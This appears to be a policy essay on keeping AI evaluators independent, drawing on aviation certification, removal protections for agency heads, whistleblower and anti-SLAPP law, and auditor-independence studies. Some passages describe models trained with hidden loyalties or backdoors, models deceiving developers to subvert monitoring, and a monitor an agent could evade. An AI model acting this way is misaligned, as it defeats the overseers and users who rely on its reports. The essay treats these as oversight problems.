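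The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Around that time Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. This flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

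A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, even after estimating in December that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. China, the EU and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

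A 2020 House committee report partly blamed Boeing's influence over the FAA for the two 737 MAX crashes. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did work delegated by the FAA reported some undue pressure.

This looks like weak capture, with some qualifications. The industry had lobbied for more delegation and got it, which meets Carpenter and Moss's test of intent and action. But Boeing admitted in 2021, in a settlement worth $2.5 billion, that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which would have been unnecessary if Boeing had fully controlled the agency. The FAA was also short of staff, so it would have needed to delegate some work even with honest officials. Few people concluded that passengers would be safer with no FAA. Congress instead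 gave the agency more say over which company employees do delegated work and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them.

An AI inspectorate would also be tempted to delegate, and sooner. The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If one technical employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. They could not watch several developers around the clock, so they would ask the developers for test results. A law that puts inspectors inside companies without paying for enough of them could recreate Boeing's arrangement while appearing stricter.

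### Political control of the testers

The main objection to government inspectors is that a president or minister can often dismiss them, even though a developer cannot. Critics can cite plenty of evidence for this from the US centre.

The US AI Safety Institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and gave it a new mission to test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and oppose what it considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. A body that judges American companies and also defends them abroad has a conflict of interest. Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because the old commission both promoted and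 regulated nuclear power.

The changes came faster in 2026. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its test results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

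An administration official told The Information that the three officials were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, since a tester whom the president listens to may achieve more than an independent one whose reports nobody reads. But it is hard to see the centre as a stronger public check when it has been silent since the summer and outsiders can no longer see what it finds.

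Britain's institute is exposed to political pressure too. In February 2025, ministers renamed it, shifted its emphasis further towards security and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The European Commission, which runs the EU AI Office, also negotiates trade with Washington.

### Models that favour the president

In the Policy Gradients newsletter, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman identified a subtler problem: a developer could train hidden objectives into a model without users noticing. The model might have a general ideological slant, a backdoor that makes it misbehave when a certain trigger appears, or a secret loyalty that leads it to advance one person's or group's interests whenever it can. For example, a model secretly loyal to an official might overlook evidence against that official when analysing intelligence.

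They argue that executive agencies have reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, and will do so, but have no such reason to look for one that favours the executive itself. The executive also has considerable power over developers through government contracts, export licences for chips and competition law. The Pentagon alone signed agreements with four frontier companies in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. A company might supply a model loyal to the president without being asked if it thought that doing so would speed up its next approval.

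The paper does not show that any administration has obtained such a model. Its nearest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The argument about motive still holds without a proven case, since nobody is likely to find one if the only people who could look prefer not to. The executive has also begun to define bias for itself. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

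Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, with legal authority to test the models the government uses and a duty to report to Congress. Until then, they suggest that independent researchers test the commercial versions. An experiment they cite suggests this stopgap would be weak. Auditors found a planted objective only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. Outsiders testing a commercial product mostly have the same limited access as that team, and the version a defence agency uses may differ from the one on sale.

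### Can the law protect an inspector from a president?

American federal judges have the strongest job protection of any officials in the country. They serve for life unless removed by impeachment, and Congress may not cut their pay. Congress long gave the heads of some agencies weaker protection, through fixed terms and a rule that the president could dismiss them only for a good reason. Copying that weaker protection would have been an obvious plan for an AI inspectorate.

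The Supreme Court largely closed that route on 29 June 2026, when it ruled for President Trump by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter. In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, their dismissal letters said that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision explicitly overrules Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 case on which such protections had rested. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people who exercise the president's power must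 answer to the president.

Roberts left some exceptions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that his opinion named the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as offices that do not necessarily carry executive power. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explained that the Court ruled against the administration the same day when it tried to fire a member of the Federal Reserve's board, but on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case. An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the Federal Reserve's exception because setting binding standards, blocking releases and imposing penalties are ordinary executive functions. A president could therefore probably dismiss the head of any agency that did what the SAFE AI Act proposes.

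Congress has more freedom with agencies that work for it. The Supreme Court majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own functions, provided that it does not "foist those agencies upon the President" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is one possible model. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so a congressional AI evaluator could test and report but not stop a release.

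Congress can therefore protect a tester from the president or give the tester power over developers, but it will struggle to do both in one office. A sensible compromise would have a congressional team test models and an executive agency decide what to do about the results. The agency could still ignore a warning, but it could not keep Congress from seeing it. It is unsettled how far a congressional team could go in demanding permanent access to private companies. Congress could also close the team by cutting its funding, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

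Protected budgets have similar limits. They can shield an agency from outside opponents, but not from a director who wants it to do less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director asked for no money for the next quarter. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

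Requiring a president to give reasons for a dismissal offers even less protection. Federal law obliges the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. In June 2025, the president also fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the NRC, the model for resident inspection. The inspectors at the plants kept their jobs, which suggests that career staff may be less exposed than agency leaders. However, the administration has also moved to make many policy-related civil servants easier to dismiss.

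After Slaughter, protecting inspectors' findings is more promising than protecting the officials themselves. Congress could require inspectors to send each report to its committees on the day the Commerce Secretary receives it, and to publish a version without dangerous details by a fixed date. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have to break the law to go quiet as the US centre did this summer. The rule would not cover tests that a nervous director decided not to run. Congress would probably hear about those only from staff, and speaking up is already risky. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the centre's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect colleagues still in government.

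## The case for legal protection of insiders and uninvited researchers

Some reformers distrust anyone appointed to check AI developers, because a developer can stop inviting an evaluator and a president can replace an inspector's boss. They would use the law mainly to keep employees free to speak and uninvited researchers free to test. Nobody chose these people to judge a company's safety, so they can't have been picked for being agreeable.

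Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Insiders sometimes get around that control by speaking publicly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, with a warning of existential risk, went viral in September, and that the company's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The resignation may not have caused the essay, since companies were also disclosing new incidents that month. But the researcher did not have to agree with Anthropic beforehand on what to cover.

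### Audits that reassure too much

The same reformers argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that companies could cite an audit as proof of good conduct even when it was too narrow or lenient to prove anything.

In August 2012, Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, obtained a certificate for good working conditions, including fire safety, through the Italian firm RINA. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court eventually convicted two men of arson, but workers had been kept from escaping by barred windows and locked exits, which a safety audit is supposed to find.

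An early AI case that did less harm involved HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. In January 2021 the company publicised a favourable outside audit, but Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the audit had examined a much narrower use of the product than the announcement suggested.

A clean report should be more reassuring when the audit was more likely to catch a problem. Suppose 30% of developers have a serious hidden flaw. If an audit catches 20% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 26%. A reader who wrongly assumes that the audit catches 90% will put the chance at about 4%, and the developer benefits from that mistake without having to lie.

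This is a better argument against overselling audits than against holding them. Without METR's pilot, Anthropic might still have a monitor that an agent could evade by changing one setting. But the argument explains why critics want someone who can contradict a report that finds no problems.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Employees expose corporate fraud more often than auditors do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and errors that an auditor made the client correct quietly, so it may understate what auditors achieve.

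Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result.

### How a whistleblower claim works

Whistleblower law tries to reduce the harm people suffer for speaking up. A statute has to define whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, what counts as retaliation, who must prove what, and what a successful claimant gets. A Sarbanes-Oxley Act case involving someone whose job required independence shows how these parts fit together.

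Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that managers on the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. UBS fired him in 2012. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covered Murray because he worked for a listed company. It protected his complaint to his supervisor if he reasonably believed that the managers were breaking SEC rules, and it also protects complaints to federal agencies and members of Congress. The act prohibits employers from retaliating through dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats or harassment.

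Murray and UBS disagreed over what a fired employee has to prove. The employee must show that the complaint was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway. UBS said it was cutting costs. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Murray did not also have to prove that UBS had meant to retaliate. A jury had awarded him about $900,000, but in 2025, 13 years after he lost his job, an appeals court ordered a new trial over a jury instruction.

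Murray got further than most employees who file complaints under the act. Richard Moberly, in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), examined more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years, including every determination by the Department of Labor, which hears these complaints first. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those decided at a hearing. Some complaints must have been weak, and the win rates leave out people who settled. But Moberly found that officials had read the act narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Employees often lost on a legal point, such as missing the filing deadline, before anyone weighed their evidence. Congress later extended the deadline from 90 days to 180.

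### Paying people to come forward

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers financial rewards for reporting securities violations. Someone whose original information leads to SEC penalties above $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that these awards have totaled more than $2.2 billion for 444 people since 2012. Outside auditors generally cannot claim an award for what they learn during a legally required audit, with some exceptions, for instance when 120 days have passed since they reported the matter internally.

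The evidence for awards is stronger than the evidence for protection alone. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health companies often bill the government, and an older law, the False Claims Act, lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf and keep a share. Health care differs in other ways too, so later researchers looked for cleaner comparisons. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used court rulings that made False Claims Act awards more attractive in some parts of the country than in others. Where awards were more attractive, whistleblowers brought more cases, the Justice Department investigated them for longer, and more ended in a settlement. This is evidence against the fear that money mainly attracts baseless claims. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that Dodd-Frank's scheme cut the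 likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to such awards, compared with companies whose whistleblowers already had similar incentives under state law.

An award scheme for AI whistleblowers would need penalties large enough to fund meaningful awards. SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% award for one violation would usually be at most $300,000. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity to keep his right to criticise the company. The FRONTIER Act proposes penalties of up to $1 million a day. Thirty days at the maximum rate would produce an award of $3 million to $9 million under Dodd-Frank's 10% to 30% share.

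### The laws compared

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | Double back pay, plus possible awards |
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
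| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Reinstatement and full back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, serious dangers, and security lapses that expose advanced AI to theft | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

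SB 53 follows Sarbanes-Oxley on the burden of proof, but it narrowly limits which reports by covered employees it protects when the developer has broken no law. The employee must report a specific and substantial danger arising from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An engineer who foresees 40 deaths is not protected on this ground, and few people can estimate such numbers before an accident. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised Kokotajlo without charge, welcomed protection that went beyond illegal conduct but told TIME that uncertainty about what the law covers might deter people.

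Breaches of the law are easier to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, whatever their role, who tells the authorities that a developer has broken SB 53. This could help evaluators indirectly, because SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company withheld records from an evaluator and then told the public that outsiders had fully checked its safeguards, an employee who knew this was false could report it to the state attorney general.

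SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who files a report, and brief directors every quarter. But the law does not stop a company from trying to identify who used the channel, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A lawsuit for damages is a bigger threat than that fine to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

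The proposed federal act would fill several of these gaps. It would cover any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum death toll. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposal will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed it.

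Some AI employees may already have federal protection without knowing it. Several frontier companies hold Pentagon contracts, and an existing law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It is less clear how the law would apply to a danger unrelated to the contract. In May, the Senate passed a bill to widen this protection. The text printed by congress.wiki (2026) replaces "an employee" with "a protected individual".

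European law goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive is the only one of the five measures that protects some people who go to the press. It protects them when the authorities have failed to act within the deadline (usually three months), when there is an imminent danger to the public, or when there is good reason to expect retaliation or collusion. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through an online inbox.

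The protection has two large gaps for frontier AI. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive points out that it protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship, so an engineer on a Californian contract could use the inbox but would not be protected. The guide also says it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. National versions of the directive differ as well, especially in their rules on going public.

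### Telling an evaluator

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack lists the eligible recipients as the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include an outside evaluator such as METR. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". SB 53 provides a route to the directors and protects reports to some officials, but it does not include the independent organisation.

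The federal bill would protect disclosures to another person "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate misconduct. An auditor hired under the White House accord might fit that description, but an unpaid evaluator with a narrow list of questions fits it less well.

Evaluators also need protection, and how much they get depends on who pays them. SB 53 gives them none, and it excludes contractors, whom developers often use for red-teaming. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the individual's work, so it would protect a red-teamer whom OpenAI pays directly. METR's staff work for METR, which takes no fees from developers. The bill would protect them if METR fired them for going to Congress, but probably not if OpenAI ended their access for the same reason. Refusing fees makes METR more independent, but it may also leave its staff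 without protection against retaliation by developers.

Firms that give in to their clients are a separate problem, which older law helps address. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of private contractors to listed companies, partly because Congress was concerned about outside accountants and lawyers after Enron. An accountant who challenged a client's accounts, as Carl Bass did at Andersen, could now bring a claim if his own firm punished him for it.

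The EU directive offers a practical solution. It covers contractors, suppliers and people who work under them, and it lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an independent evaluator, employees covered by the directive could speak to the evaluator through that channel with full legal protection. American developers could voluntarily do the same, but SB 53 would not protect everyone who used the channel.

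### The OpenAI dismissals as a hypothetical claim

Suppose the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October sued under SB 53. The facts are still disputed, but the published accounts show where their claim would be strong or weak.

They would first have to be covered employees, meaning people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. All three worked on safety, so they have a good case for being covered, although no court has yet defined the limits of "covered employee".

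Each would then need a protected disclosure. By Korbak's account, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. Those conversations would not qualify, however serious the information, because METR is not an eligible recipient. His position would improve if he had also told a manager that he reasonably believed OpenAI had broken SB 53, for example by misleading the public about its safeguards.

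Balesni has a stronger case on recipients, since he says he discussed his work with senior executives and board members. But he would also have to show that he reported a specific danger or a breach of the law, which is different from encouraging companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang's account of the executive's email includes no safety warning, so she would need evidence of a separate one.

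If any of them overcame these obstacles, they would have to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. Suspicious timing and internal messages could help. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. It would probably rely on its investigation and on its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper system access as misconduct. The researchers could ask whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others, and whether its rules on working with METR were clear at the time.

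A court could accept that OpenAI fired Korbak because of what he told METR and still reject his SB 53 claim. He could also argue that METR's inquiry was an investigation under OpenAI's policy, which forbids retaliation for taking part in one, though the policy mainly describes internal investigations. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, suggests that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. For that claim to succeed, a court would have to find that public policy favours candour with evaluators, even though California does not require developers to use them.

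A researcher with a sound claim could ask for a court order before the trial. When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The three researchers have warned of the same effect at OpenAI (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

A pending case against xAI may provide some guidance. Devin Kim, an early employee, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings on its chatbot Grok to the company's leaders. He sued in June 2026, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw. SB 53 had not taken effect when he lost his job, so the case depends on older California law. No court has ruled on his allegations.

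### Agreements to stay silent

A company can also discourage criticism by contract. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even using public facts. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI apologised after the press coverage and promised not to enforce the terms.

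That July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had made staff give up their right to federal awards and get the company's consent before speaking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. SEC rules prohibit companies from obstructing people who try to contact the agency. In 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that made no exception for reports to the SEC, while California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000.

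SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, and the federal bill would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold think this matters even where a court would probably have struck down the contract, because few people want to fight a former employer in court to find out. But neither measure protects people who criticize a developer in the press or talk to a watchdog group. A developer could still pay a departing employee not to tell the next evaluator about matters the law doesn't cover.

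### Testing without an invitation

To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher outside the company has to ask it to, which usually breaks the terms of use. The developer can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

Social media companies have used this power. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting data on political advertising with volunteers' help. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation.

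In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. The legal promise is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Researchers need both because protection from lawsuits doesn't let them keep testing if their accounts are closed. Some companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research but kept the final decision on who was acting in good faith.

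The law only partly protects uninvited researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for bias or deception. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mostly from account bans and terms of use. Congress could address those obstacles directly by limiting what terms of use may forbid.

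Developers can fairly object that criminals will also claim to be doing research, and that nobody can tell them from real researchers by a single request. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could review suspensions afterwards. Vetting would bring back some of the selection that uninvited research is meant to avoid, but the outside body would do the selecting instead of the developer. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, advance vetting seems justified despite this drawback.

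Uninvited researchers also see less, because they cannot inspect a training run or an internal prototype. They can test released models and search the public internet, as did the researchers who found the OpenAI agents' posts on the German website.

### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

The cost of defending a lawsuit can ruin an evaluator even if they win. Suits brought mainly to silence critics are known as strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask for early dismissal if the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The court then dismisses the claim unless the company shows a reasonable chance of winning, and a company that loses this argument normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The request also generally halts demands for documents, which can be the most expensive part of a lawsuit.

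Elon Musk's company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting data in breach of X's terms, after the center had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, partly under this law, and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. It had also sued another critic, Media Matters, in Texas, where federal courts do not apply the state's equivalent law. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024 and blamed its legal battles.

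Congress could remove this incentive to choose a friendlier court by passing a federal law against SLAPPs. The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, which member states had to put into effect by May 2026, but it covers only cross-border cases.

These laws protect evaluators less than they protect independent critics, because evaluators sign contracts. If METR published something that OpenAI had properly redacted, OpenAI might show that it had a reasonable chance of winning a claim for breach of contract, and the case would continue. The laws also don't usually help against subpoenas like those OpenAI sent to its critics. The recipient has to ask a judge to cancel or narrow them.

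### The employers' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reason to keep some information secret. A stolen model could help a hostile state, and a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help a terrorist. Bullock and Arnold, who support the federal bill, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take valuable technical secrets to competitors. Leaks to campaign groups could also make staff write less frankly about risks.

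Supporters of stronger protection reply that the law can limit who receives a secret without punishing the person who reports it. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The federal AI bill likewise protects reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, but not to journalists.

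By that logic, it would be a small step for Congress or California to protect employees who give information relevant to an assessment to an evaluator the developer has already let in. Such an evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement, has often passed the company's security checks, and would still have a duty not to publish real secrets. The developer would lose some control over which employees speak, but it could reasonably insist on secure channels and on keeping model weights and weapons-related details out of them. It would find it harder to justify preventing the engineers who built its models from speaking to people it trusts to examine them.

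## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

The evaluators a developer trusts are usually ones it has chosen, and it often pays them or gives them free computing. The best evidence on whether this distorts findings comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors, then measured both the pollution and what the auditors reported.

### The Gujarat experiment

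Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Originally, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, because the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity.

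*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. A plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. That was well below the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), nearly twice what plants under the old system reported paying and enough to cover proper measurements at an average plant. Staff from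 engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. In the re-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

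The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the re-checks found 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Plants under the new system also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly through cleaner wastewater. Capping the readings of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group lowers this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. More truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator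 was likely to act on them, and few AI evaluators today have a regulator likely to act on their reports.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment cannot show how much each of the original four changes contributed, because the plants received them together. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes depend on one another. If a central pool paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but their work was not re-checked, plants could still pay them secretly. Re-checks would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work. The experiment did not test this economic reasoning.

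Some separate evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped, though it is weaker than the main results. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system drifted down, consistent with plants cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as accuracy pay began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the bonus began at all plants under the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The researchers also found tentative signs that re-checks helped on their own. Auditors who had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

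### What happened when borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American investors once paid for ratings of corporate bonds, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers.

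Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P, but afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

However, higher ratings are not always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after both agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, compared with those of agencies that investors paid. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. This is the best argument for letting AI developers pay their evaluators, but it is weaker in AI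 than in finance because developers have given METR private information without paying it.

Evidence is mixed on whether competition keeps credit rating agencies honest by letting investors ignore the lenient ones. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure weakened the temptation to inflate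 ratings. These results give little reason to rely on competition to maintain standards when the rated company chooses the rater, though they do not show that competition always lowers them.

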